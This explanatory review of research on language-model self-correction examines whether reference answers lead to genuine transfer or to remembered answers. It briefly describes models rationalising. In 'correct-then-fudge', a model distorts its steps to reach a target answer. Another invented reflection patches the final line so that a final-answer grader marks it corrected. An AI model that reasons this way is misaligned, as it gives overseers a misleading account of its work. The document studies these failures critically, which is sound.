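# Self-correction with reference solutions: better reasoning or remembered answers?

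## What a model can gain from seeing the correct answer

In research on large language models, self-correction means that a model reviews an answer it has given and writes a new one. Researchers often show the model the correct answer, or a full worked solution, alongside its failed attempt. The second answer is then usually better, but it is much less clear that the model has learned anything, since it can simply copy the correct answer.

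A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and then writes its response one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. On a mathematical question, the model usually writes a chain of reasoning, the intermediate steps that lead to its final answer. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. It changes the model itself, whereas a lesson in a prompt only affects what the model writes in response to that prompt.

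A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, illustrates the remaining terms. It is used as an example in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Christina invites 16 friends to a party. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not turn up, and each bag costs $2. How much will she spend? OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took a quarter off the 16 friends, leaving 12, then multiplied 12 by 0.75 to get 9 bags, and answered $18. That response is a failed attempt because its final answer is wrong. The reference answer, or ground truth, is the known correct result without any steps, here $24. A reference solution adds the derivation: 0.75 × 16 = 12 bags, and 12 × $2 = $24. A reflection is text in which the model comments on an attempt, says what went wrong, or gives itself advice.

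### The reflection loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was one of two papers from March 2023 that made reflection a standard technique. A single model wrote an answer, gave feedback on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds and without any training. Scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The paper attributes this to the model's failure to notice errors, since on 94% of the problems ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

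*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a verdict and a memory. The model makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and the model writes a reflection on the failure, which goes into the prompt for the next try. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the answer with the reference answer and returned only right or wrong. The model scored 8 points higher with the reflection in its prompt than with only the latest attempt. Shen, Shen and Yao (2026), in *CoMem*, still trace the loop to these two papers, but they object that the model that failed also writes the reflections and tends to repeat one explanation from try to try.

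### Three settings

Studies of self-correction differ in how much the model learns from outside between its two answers, and the results differ accordingly.

Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model reviewing its own work with no outside help, and in their tests it lowered accuracy. After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 of the problems. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Those models are old, and more recent results are better. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) averaged several models on roughly 100 questions per benchmark and found that the Self-Refine loop raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 81.8% on the harder MATH benchmark. On GSM8K, however, asking for step-by-step reasoning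 in the first prompt did just as well (92.0%), and models specially trained in reasoning gained little from further correction.

In the next setting, the model learns only that its answer was wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so it corrected about a third of its wrong answers. The loop also stopped as soon as an answer was right, so the model couldn't replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Judging the answers this way requires the reference answer, so the model receives a little information about the reference even in this setting.

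Finally, the model may see the reference answer or solution itself. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models their own failed attempts and the correct answers, asked for reflections, and put those reflections in the prompt for a second try.

The critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes any correction that relies on ground-truth answers as "unrealistic". This is hard to dispute for everyday use, because somebody who already has the answer does not need the model. It is a weaker objection to using answers in training. Problems with known answers are plentiful, and a model could practise on them before it meets problems without any. The question is then whether the practice carries over.

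### Three reflections with the same score

Suppose that GPT-3.5 had seen the $24 after its failed attempt. It might have written any of these reflections, which are invented for illustration:

- "The 0.75 already allows for the guests who stay away. I took them off first and then applied 0.75 to the 12 who were left, so I made the deduction twice. I should multiply 0.75 by all 16 invitations."
- "Nine bags cost $18. Christina will also want three spare bags, which cost another $6, so the total is $24."
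- "My answer of $18 was incorrect. The correct total is $24."

The first finds the faulty step. The second leaves that step alone and changes the last line so that the total matches. The third restates the answer. With any of them in its prompt, the model will probably answer $24, and a grader who checks only final answers will mark all three as corrected.

Models do produce this kind of patch. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of pupils' errors, so they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a wrong answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. In one problem about a package of spoons, the model worked out the correct number, 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to reach the required 4. The researchers call this "correct-then-fudge". The target there was a wrong answer, but a model could force its reasoning to reach a correct answer in the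 same way.

GPT-3.5's real review of the Christina problem, written without seeing any reference, is odder than the invented ones. The model wrote that its earlier figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest was wrong, although the problem states that exact figure. It then multiplied 16 by 0.75 anyway and got $24. Huang and colleagues count this as a successful correction, and the final answer is correct, but the diagnosis is mistaken.

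Distinguishing such cases requires checking the reasoning steps. The coding scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has separate labels for lucky guesses, where invalid reasoning leads to a correct answer, and for reasoning that looks reverse-engineered from the answer. Most studies of self-correction report final-answer accuracy without making these distinctions.

### Four routes to a higher score

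A reference can raise the score on a second try by at least four routes, and several may operate at once.

A model may improve just from knowing that its first answer was wrong. If it solves problems like Christina's on 60% of its tries, more or less at random, and tries again only where it failed, it reaches 84% (the original 60, plus 60% of the remaining 40) without reflecting or learning anything. Some of the gain from verdicts probably comes from such retries. Huang and colleagues also took a majority vote over three fresh answers from an earlier version of GPT-3.5, with no verdict or review, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

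The reference may also rule out options. If Christina's problem came with four possible answers, a verdict against $18 would leave three, and a blind guess would succeed 33% of the time instead of 25%. After another wrong answer, it would succeed half the time. With an open numerical answer, the same verdict rules out almost nothing. Elimination may therefore account for some of the improvement in older results. With verdicts, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, which was a larger gain than on GSM8K. Renze and Guven's exam was also entirely multiple-choice.

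The most direct way a reference can help is by giving the answer away, as it does in both the patched reflection and the restated one. Writing a chain of reasoning after learning which answer it must reach is called rationalisation. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a chain can justify the answer instead of deriving it, and that the answer will be missing when the model has to reason for itself. Answer leakage is the broader term for any information about the correct answer that reaches the model, or its training signal, by a route that will not exist when the model is used. Leakage is hard to prevent. Renze and Guven deleted the answers from their reflections but acknowledged that the explanations and step-by-step solutions still pointed towards them.

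Lastly, the reference may teach a method. A model could learn from the worked solution to deduct an amount only once, and from the number it applies to.

Only this last route should help on a new problem. Suppose 100 people have booked with a caterer, who cooks 0.9 meals per booked guest because one guest in ten stays away. Each meal costs $10, so the right answer is 90 meals and $900. A model that repeats the old mistake subtracts the absent guests first, calculates 0.9 × 90 = 81 meals, and answers $810. The reflection that identified the double deduction would correct this. The one about spare bags would, if anything, add three meals and bring the total to $840, and knowing that Christina spent $24 would not help.

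### What counts as improvement

From here on, genuine improvement means transfer, which means the model does better on problems it has not seen, with no reference available. Remembering the answer to one problem does not count. After fine-tuning on the party problem, a model may answer $24 whenever it reads about Christina and her 16 friends, but still wrongly answer $810 on the caterer problem.

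It is harder to tell whether a model has learned a method or has only become more likely to use an ability it already had. Perhaps GPT-3.5 could already solve the party problem on two tries out of five, and training only made the successful reasoning more frequent. That would raise scores on new problems too, which users would welcome, but the reference would not have taught the model a new method. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes training small models to match a copy that had read the solution. In one model, much of the gain remained when the copy no longer had the solution, and the paper suggests that such training improves access to reasoning the model already possessed. A gain on unseen problems is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the model learned a method from the reference.

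Researchers can partly measure the difference by drawing k responses to each problem and reporting two figures. The first, avg@k, is the average share of the k responses that are correct. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) explains that this equals the expected success rate of a single try. The second, pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of the k responses solves. The invented figures below show how many of four responses were correct on each of four problems, before training and after two kinds of training.

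| | Before | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina's gift bags | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second problem | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third problem | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth problem | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| avg@4 | 6/16 = 37.5% | 8/16 = 50% | 8/16 = 50% |
| pass@4 | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |

A made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but left it unable to solve the third problem at all. B made it able to solve the fourth. Somebody who asks each question only once would see no difference between A and B. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, calls A's pattern sharpening and B's expansion.

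Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found sharpening in models whose training rewarded correct final answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the untrained models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 tries at each. Training does not always have this effect. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a method that kept an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of its untrained version on four mathematics benchmarks at every number of tries up to 128.

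Luck can inflate pass@k, since a model with many tries will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The effect is so strong on multiple-choice questions that the *INFUSER* comparison leaves them out. It seems modest for open-ended math problems. Yue and colleagues read the responses to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that their untrained model had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

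The simplest studies of correction with a reference change only the prompt, then test the model on the same question or on new ones. Others fine-tune a model on reasoning written with access to the answer, or train it against a copy of itself that is given the solution. The most informative of these training studies repeat the training with the reference removed, swapped or made wrong. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from mathematics and from freely downloadable models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the findings may not apply to the largest models or to subjects where answers are harder to check.

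## Prompting experiments on the same question and on new ones

Prompting experiments leave the model unchanged and vary only the text it reads before it answers. Most of them ask the model the same question twice, so the second answer may be better even if the model has learned no lesson. Only a smaller group, mostly from 2025 and 2026, can show transfer, because these experiments draw lessons from one set of problems and test them on another.

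### The reference answer as a stopping rule

Some of the best-known early gains from self-correction depended on the reference answer, even though the model never read it. Huang and colleagues found that two methods from 2023, Reflexion and a similar loop called RCI, stopped as soon as an answer matched the reference. RCI's reported gains were about 7 percentage points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues ran loops of this kind for up to two rounds, once with the stopping rule and once without it, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

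| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Reference stops the loop | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

In all six cases, a gain became a loss. The largest drop was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues think that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards a different one.

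Random guessing could produce most of the rise to 89.7% under the stopping rule. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a guesser that avoided its earlier choices would find the right one a quarter of the time on the first retry and a third of the time on the second. It would correct half of its errors in two rounds. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the questions wrong, and correcting half of those would have raised its score to 87.9%, less than two points below the actual result.

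Self-correction lowered accuracy on GSM8K with all three wordings of the review request. Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%. Huang and colleagues also tried a debate, in which several copies of an early GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, the debate reached 83.0%, while a majority vote reached 88.2%. On a writing task where Self-Refine had reported a large improvement, they put the full requirements into the first prompt. The model then scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after correcting itself.

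Newer tests show more mixed results. On CorrectBench, the benchmark by Tie and colleagues on which the Self-Refine loop did well, RCI gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and lost 3.7 on CommonSenseQA, far from its original results. Reflexion lost 18.8 points on GSM8K without outside tools but gained 3.4 with them. The largest improvements came on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. However, GPQA questions normally have four options, so the models' first answers were less accurate than random guesses. Part of the improvement may come from correcting badly formed first answers.

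CorrectBench therefore weakens the claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning at all. It is harder to reconcile with the survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which attributes successful self-correction mainly to reliable outside feedback and large-scale fine-tuning. But CorrectBench's loop improves answers without a reference, so it provides little evidence about what a model gains from having one.

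### Reflecting on the correct answer

Renze and Guven showed models the answer itself. They assembled an exam of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten sets covering science, mathematics, medicine, law, logic, English and common sense. They tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 2 7B, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's wording, set to zero.

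For every question it had failed, the model then read its own reasoning and the correct option and wrote a reflection in five parts:

- an explanation of the mistake
- keywords for the type of error
- a new step-by-step solution
- instructions for solving this problem
- general advice for similar problems

A find-and-replace program blanked out the letters and wording of the answer options. The model then tried the question again with one of the five parts in its prompt. For comparison, it also tried with all five parts, with all five without the blanking, and with no reflection, only the information that its earlier answer had been wrong.

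The paper reports accuracy over the whole exam, which makes the effects look smaller than they were. GPT-4 answered 786 questions correctly at first and was not asked those again, so only the other 214 could be corrected. With the redacted solution, it corrected 139 of them, or 65%, which raised its accuracy from 78.6% to 92.5%.

| In GPT-4's second prompt | Accuracy | Errors repaired | Share of 214 errors |
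|---|---|---|---|
| Only "your answer was wrong" | 82.7% | 41 | 19% |
| Keywords | 83.2% | 46 | 21% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 54 | 25% |
| Instructions | 84.9% | 63 | 29% |
| Explanation | 87.6% | 90 | 42% |
| Step-by-step solution | 92.5% | 139 | 65% |
| All five parts, redacted | 93.2% | 146 | 68% |
| All five parts, unredacted | 97.1% | 185 | 86% |

The results in the upper half of the table are compatible with elimination. Ruling out the wrong first answer raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33% on a question with four options and from 20% to 25% on one with five. More than half of GPT-4's errors were in the law and algebra sets, which have five options, so guessing among the remaining options would correct a little under 30% of all the errors. GPT-4 did no better than that when given keywords, advice or instructions, and it did worse when told only that its answer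 was wrong.

This does not prove that GPT-4 was guessing. The questions it failed were the hard ones, with tempting wrong options, and the retry prompt printed in the paper does not repeat the model's earlier choice. Renze and Guven suggest that the model either answered more carefully or reached the same answer again and switched to its second choice, but they did not test which explanation is right.

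The explanation and the solution clearly beat elimination, but both can reveal the answer even after redaction. For example, one problem that the researchers placed in the reflection prompt is to count the letters in the name of Iowa State University's home city, do the same for the state, and multiply the two counts. The options are 16, 20, 24 and 32. The sample solution counts four letters in Ames and four in Iowa, then multiplies 4 by 4 to get 16. If the program deletes the 16, the reader can still work it out from 4 × 4.

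Renze and Guven concede this indirect leakage in a footnote, where they point out that the model produced the information by itself from only the correct answer. That is fair but does not help much, because the correct answer is what allowed the model to choose between a derivation that ends in 16 and one that ends in 32. The redaction also often deleted harmless words. The 65% therefore reflects unknown amounts of both leakage and useful explanation, and the experiment cannot separate them.

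The general advice is the part of the reflection that most resembles a reusable lesson, but it fixed only 13 more errors than just saying that the answer was wrong.

Scores in this experiment could not fall, because the researchers added each repaired error to the original total of correct answers. They report p < 0.001 for every type of reflection on every model, using a test that compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. As the paper notes, the second number was always zero. Repairing 13 of the 214 errors would have been enough to reach that significance level, and random guessing would have repaired about 60. In ordinary use nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and a model that reviewed all 1,000 might have changed some of the 786 correct answers to wrong ones.

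The pattern also differs between models more than the paper's summary suggests. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 249 errors. It corrected 25% of them when it was told only that it had been wrong, 27% when it also had its own redacted solution, and 89% when the answer was visible. For this model, writing out a solution corrected five more errors than trying again without one. Llama 2 7B made 703 errors and corrected just 28% of them even when nothing was blanked out, so it often failed to use an answer that was in its prompt.

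Renze and Guven write that repeating the same questions is useful only as an experiment. They recommend storing reflections and retrieving them for similar but not identical problems.

### Wrong and right answers side by side

A cleaner way to test a lesson is to apply it to a new problem. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts, each built from eight practice problems. The first gave each problem with only a correct solution. The second put a wrong solution before the correct one. The third added a written correction between the two, explaining what was wrong and how to fix it. The model then solved new mathematical problems.

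The wrong solutions were real mistakes by older or smaller models, and GPT-4 wrote the corrections. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn from other models' errors, which is a little different from self-correction. The experiment's advantage is that the prompt contains no information about the answer to the test problem.

Across seven models and four sets of problems, the models did best with the pairs without corrections. On new problems, these pairs beat worked examples by an average of 1.6 percentage points and pairs with corrections by 1.9. On average, then, the models did slightly worse with the corrected pairs than with worked examples, which show no mistakes. The pairs without corrections beat worked examples in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and problem set. The following results show how widely the effect varied. ASDiv is a set of school problems, and PRM800K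 contains competition problems.

| Accuracy on new problems (%) | Worked examples | Pairs with corrections | Pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (updated version), GSM8K | 75.6 | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, PRM800K | 43.9 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| WizardLM, GSM8K | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Command R+ (updated version), PRM800K | 31.9 | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| Command R (first version), ASDiv | 77.6 | 69.6 | 70.1 |

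The first version of Command R did worse with plain pairs than with worked examples on three of the four problem sets. Both versions of Command R+ also did worse on the competition problems.

Adding wrong solutions also makes a prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues also tested prompts of the same length with fourteen worked examples. Across all tasks, the pairs of wrong and correct solutions still did better more than 80% of the time, but the largest gains shrank considerably. On GSM8K, the updated Command R+ reached 85.2% with fourteen worked examples and 86.3% with the pairs, so most of its ten-point improvement did not require showing it any mistakes.

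The study reports larger effects on other tasks, but these need more careful interpretation. When the models had to edit a wrong solution into a correct one, they scored 4.4 points higher with the pairs than with worked examples. However, this task reveals to the model that the solution is wrong, which is again information from a reference. When the models had to judge whether a solution was right, human raters scored their explanations from 0 to 2. The average was 0.68 after worked examples, 0.98 after pairs and 1.01 after pairs with corrections. Seeing examples of good corrections apparently did almost nothing to help the models, even when they had to write corrections themselves. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the corrections constrain the model unnecessarily, but they did not test this directly.

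*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) reports results that point the opposite way. It tested fixed examples on nine benchmarks that ranged from arithmetic to legal questions. GPT-3.5 averaged 61.2% with worked examples, 57.0% with pairs of wrong and right solutions, and 60.3% when the pairs included a reflection. The three formats ranked the same for Llama 3.1 8B, and adding wrong solutions to the right ones lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 84.8% to 76.2%.

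The kind of mistake shown may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues took their method from earlier work that, according to Alazraki and colleagues, created wrong solutions by shuffling the numbers in a correct one. If Li and colleagues did the same, their prompts contained nonsensical errors, while Alazraki and colleagues' prompts contained plausible ones. Either way, the benefit of showing mistakes is small and depends on the model and the examples.

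### Lessons stored for later problems

The most recent systems collect lessons from practice problems, store them, and put the most relevant ones in the prompt for each new problem, rather than using a fixed set of examples. *CORE* (Nasvytis, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these because it stores a lesson only after a test.

The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that is much larger than most in this field. When it fails a practice problem, the system looks up the most similar problem it has solved, which may be the same problem on another try. The model compares the failed attempt with the successful one and writes a few short lessons about what made the difference. It never sees a reference solution, though it does get the results of a program that checks each answer.

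Before any learning, the model tries each practice problem ten times, which gives a baseline success rate *b*. The model then retries a failed problem with one new lesson in its prompt, and the system keeps the lesson only if the success rate is higher than *b*. The reported experiments used a single retry, so a lesson passed if the model solved the problem on that try. The system gives each lesson it keeps an initial usefulness score of 1 − *b*. Each later use on a practice problem adds another value, *r* − *b*, where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the baseline for that problem. The system averages these values and prefers lessons that have helped on problems like the current one.

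A single try is a weak test of a lesson. If the model already solves a puzzle on six tries out of ten, a useless lesson will pass 60% of the time, with a starting score of 0.4. A lesson that merely stated the puzzle's solution would pass almost every time. Later uses on other puzzles should lower both lessons' scores. The main protection against leakage, however, is the final evaluation, for which Nasvytis and colleagues froze the memory and tested the model on 100 problems not used to build it.

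The experiments used four kinds of puzzle. In matchstick arithmetic, the model moves one stick to make an equation in Roman numerals true. In Tower of Hanoi, it moves discs between pegs in a legal order. MathGAP has generated word problems, and ZebraLogic has logic grids. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Accuracy on 100 new problems (%) | No lessons | Lessons from 5 problems | From 10 | From 100 |
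|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchstick arithmetic | 68.1 | 87.3 | 90.7 | 87.0 |
| MathGAP | 47.2 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 17.9 | 40.0 | 42.3 | 42.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 50.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 66.3 |

Leaked answers cannot explain these large gains on unseen problems. CORE had the best average in nine of the twelve conditions. MemRL, which keeps a memory of summarised past attempts, did best on Tower of Hanoi with 5 practice problems (51.7%) and with 100 (72.7%). GEPA, which rewrites one general prompt, did best on ZebraLogic with 100 practice problems (70.7%).

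The model probably learned something quite narrow. It learned no more from a hundred practice problems than from five, which suggests that it picked up a few habits suited to each kind of puzzle. One lesson from MathGAP, for instance, was to update everybody's count as soon as a clue describes a transfer. The practice and test problems came from the same four families, so the experiment shows that the lessons carry over to new puzzles of a familiar type but doesn't test other types.

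The failed attempts also mattered less than the method's name, Contrastive Reflection, suggests. With ten practice problems, the full system gained 26.8 points on average. When the model reflected only on the failed attempt, it gained 23.4 points. When it reflected only on a correct attempt, it gained 20.3, about three quarters of the full improvement.

Li and colleagues built a memory from practice problems. GPT-3.5 or a smaller open model first attempted up to 800 problems per benchmark, several times each. When every attempt at a problem failed, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, wrote a diagnosis, a corrected solution and a general principle. The researchers discarded entries whose corrected solution was wrong, and they also kept problems that the first model had solved. For each test question, the system retrieved the three most similar entries.

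When the prompt included these examples but didn't tell the models whether their answers were right, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 61.2% to 66.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 64.2% to 68.2%. Much of this gain came from ordinary examples of correctly solved problems. With only those in the memory, GPT-3.5 still gained 3.8 of its 4.9 points, and Llama 1.8 of its 4.0. The gains in mathematics were small, and Llama lost 1.4 points on MATH.

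In another version, the model answers first, and the system discards any answer judged wrong and starts again with the memory in the prompt. Judging answers against the reference gave average accuracy 6.6 to 7.8 points higher, depending on the model, than letting the model judge its own answers. Three years after Huang and colleagues' paper, a hidden verdict still raised accuracy more than the memory had on its own.

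The paper's most striking result depends on that verdict. On GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones, this version corrected 46.6% of GPT-3.5's errors, while five rounds of Reflexion corrected 10.5%. Even when GPT-3.5 judged its own answers, it reached 64.0% on this set. That score is hard to reconcile with the 44.6% it scored when the same memory was in the prompt from the start, or with Llama's gain of only three points. The result needs to be independently replicated before anybody builds on it.

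Li and colleagues also removed the parts of the memory one at a time on GSM-Hard, still using the reference to judge answers. Accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.2% without the entries about mistakes, but only to 67.8% without the general principles. In CORE, by contrast, short lessons did much better than whole past attempts pasted into the prompt, for example 83.0% against 59.0% on MathGAP with ten practice problems. Model size is one possible reason for the difference. Nasvytis and colleagues report that larger models wrote more useful lessons in their early trials, and GPT-3.5 may follow a similar example more easily than a principle.

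CoMem, a system by Shen and colleagues, is designed to warn a small model (Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters) before it fails. It stores the model's failures, both repaired and unrepaired. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to read two stored cases and predict how an attempt at a different problem is likely to go wrong. They exclude the current problem from the search when preparing training examples, because its stored entry might leak its own repaired solution.

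When a model using CoMem fails a mathematical problem at test time, it is told that its answer was wrong and tries again with a new set of warnings. If the problem remains unsolved, the model gets another round, with a solution to a similar test problem in the prompt. CoMem did better than two earlier memory systems in the paper's comparisons, which are informative because those systems also had several tries. A comparison with the plain model, which answers once and isn't told whether it was right, would overstate CoMem's advantage.

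Of all these systems, MemAPO comes closest to testing whether a lesson written with access to the correct answer helps on a new question. In *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Liang, Bei and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o mini retry each practice problem up to three times. If it kept failing, the model read the question, the correct answer and all its failed attempts, then wrote one general rule for avoiding that kind of error. The prompt for every test question included all the stored rules. The test questions were separate from the practice ones, and the model answered each of them once, without being told whether it was right.

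The researchers tested the memory on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, and on mathematics questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. With no memory, the model scored 61.7% on AQuA-RAT and 39.4% on the Gaokao questions. With the error rules alone, it scored 77.9% and 60.2%. Part of the AQuA-RAT gain may come from the prompt, because MemAPO's prompt also asks the model to set out its steps, whereas the comparison without memory asked for a direct answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was enough to reach 69.5% on AQuA-RAT, so the rules may account for only about 8 of the 16 points gained. Step-by-step reasoning did not help on the Gaokao questions, so it does not explain the gain of about 21 points there, though that result comes from a single run.

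MemAPO also stores strategies from successful attempts, and these did slightly better than the error rules, scoring 80.5% and 61.0%. Adding the rules to the strategies gained only about three more correct answers on each test. The results show that rules written after failure can help on new questions. But Liang and colleagues did not also have the model write rules without seeing the correct answers, so we can't tell whether it needed them.

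## Tests of whether the model finds its own error

To correct its own work, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the first faulty step and repair it. On the party problem, GPT-3.5 would have had to detect that its answer of $18 was wrong, trace the error to the line where it reduced the 16 friends by a quarter, and multiply 0.75 by 16 instead. A correct second answer does not show that the model did any of this, so several studies have tested these abilities separately.

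### Locating the faulty step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 wrote on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing brackets in the right order. On four of the tasks, people without special training marked the first faulty step and agreed almost perfectly with one another. The best model, GPT-4, found that step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases.

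GPT-4 was not much better at judging whether an answer was wrong than a program that rejects every answer. About 85% of the answers in the test were wrong, so such a program would have scored 78 on the study's measure, which weighs misses against false alarms. GPT-4 scored between 76 and 86, depending on the task.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair errors, the researchers cut each chain just before its marked error. The model then wrote a different step and finished the problem from there. For comparison, the researchers also cut chains at random places.

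In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the location test to reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. These models write long exploratory reasoning before they answer.

| Task (all figures in %) | GPT-4 locates the error | o3 locates the error | PaLM 2 repairs wrong answers, cut at the error | PaLM 2 repairs wrong answers, cut at random |
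|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44.3 | 64.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 65.3 | 92.0 | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 67.7 | 82.7 | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 42.7 | 91.0 | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Closing brackets | 44.3 | 88.7 | 18.1 | 5.2 |

The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors is therefore out of date, at least for short chains on simple tasks. The improvement is somewhat smaller than von Recum and colleagues suggest, because they compare o3 with GPT-4's results when it judged a whole chain at once. GPT-4 did better when it judged one step at a time, as in the table. PaLM 2 made all the mistakes, so neither GPT-4 nor o3 was checking its own work.

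The other half of the 2023 paper's title, that models can correct errors once they know the location, overstated what models could do even then. Knowing the location clearly helped, since cutting at the true error repaired 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as cutting at random. But on every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

In these data, the final answer is also a poor guide to the reasoning behind it. In the logical deduction task, at least 39 of the 45 chains that reached the right answer contained a mistake.

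### The same error in a user's message

A model may be able to recognise an error but not look for it in its own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same faulty working either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own response, as if the model had just written it. In the second case, the model continued from the faulty working. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 is 3" to real mistakes in competition mathematics. The results below are averages over 14 models that do not write long reasoning before answering.

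| Accuracy (%) | One-step questions | GSM8K | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's own response | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| The same, with the word "Wait" added | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Tsui calls the gap between the top and bottom rows a blind spot. Adding a single word recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models clearly had the knowledge to answer correctly. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which rarely show anybody changing course. In most of the instruction datasets he examined, only 5 to 10% of responses contained a sentence beginning with a word like "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 such sentences in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models also showed little or no blind spot.

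However, the gap probably exaggerates how often models fail to notice errors. Several models often wrote nothing after the faulty working, which counted as a failure. When a user supplies the same working, the model has to respond, and it can ignore the working and solve the problem from scratch. An accuracy of 88.1% on GSM8K therefore doesn't mean the models found 88.1% of the errors.

The word "Wait" was also a hint that the working contained an error, and the hint was always correct because every item in the benchmark contained one. Adding "Wait" after correct working might have made some answers worse, as the review requests in Huang and colleagues' experiments did.

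Reasoning models recover well from planted errors. Von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning from nine open models, inserted a wrong step, an invented fact or another disturbance, and let the same model continue. Most models still solved most of the problems. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", and rewording that removed such phrases lowered accuracy. But the study used only problems every model had already solved. A planted error on such a problem is probably easier to catch than one the model made because it misunderstood the problem.

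### Checks that follow an answer

Results are much less favourable for natural errors. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified the reasoning steps of two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, mostly on competition mathematics. Both models usually check an answer after reaching it. DeepSeek-R1's checks turned only five wrong answers into right ones, in each case by changing only the format. QwQ's checks corrected no wrong answers and made three right ones wrong.

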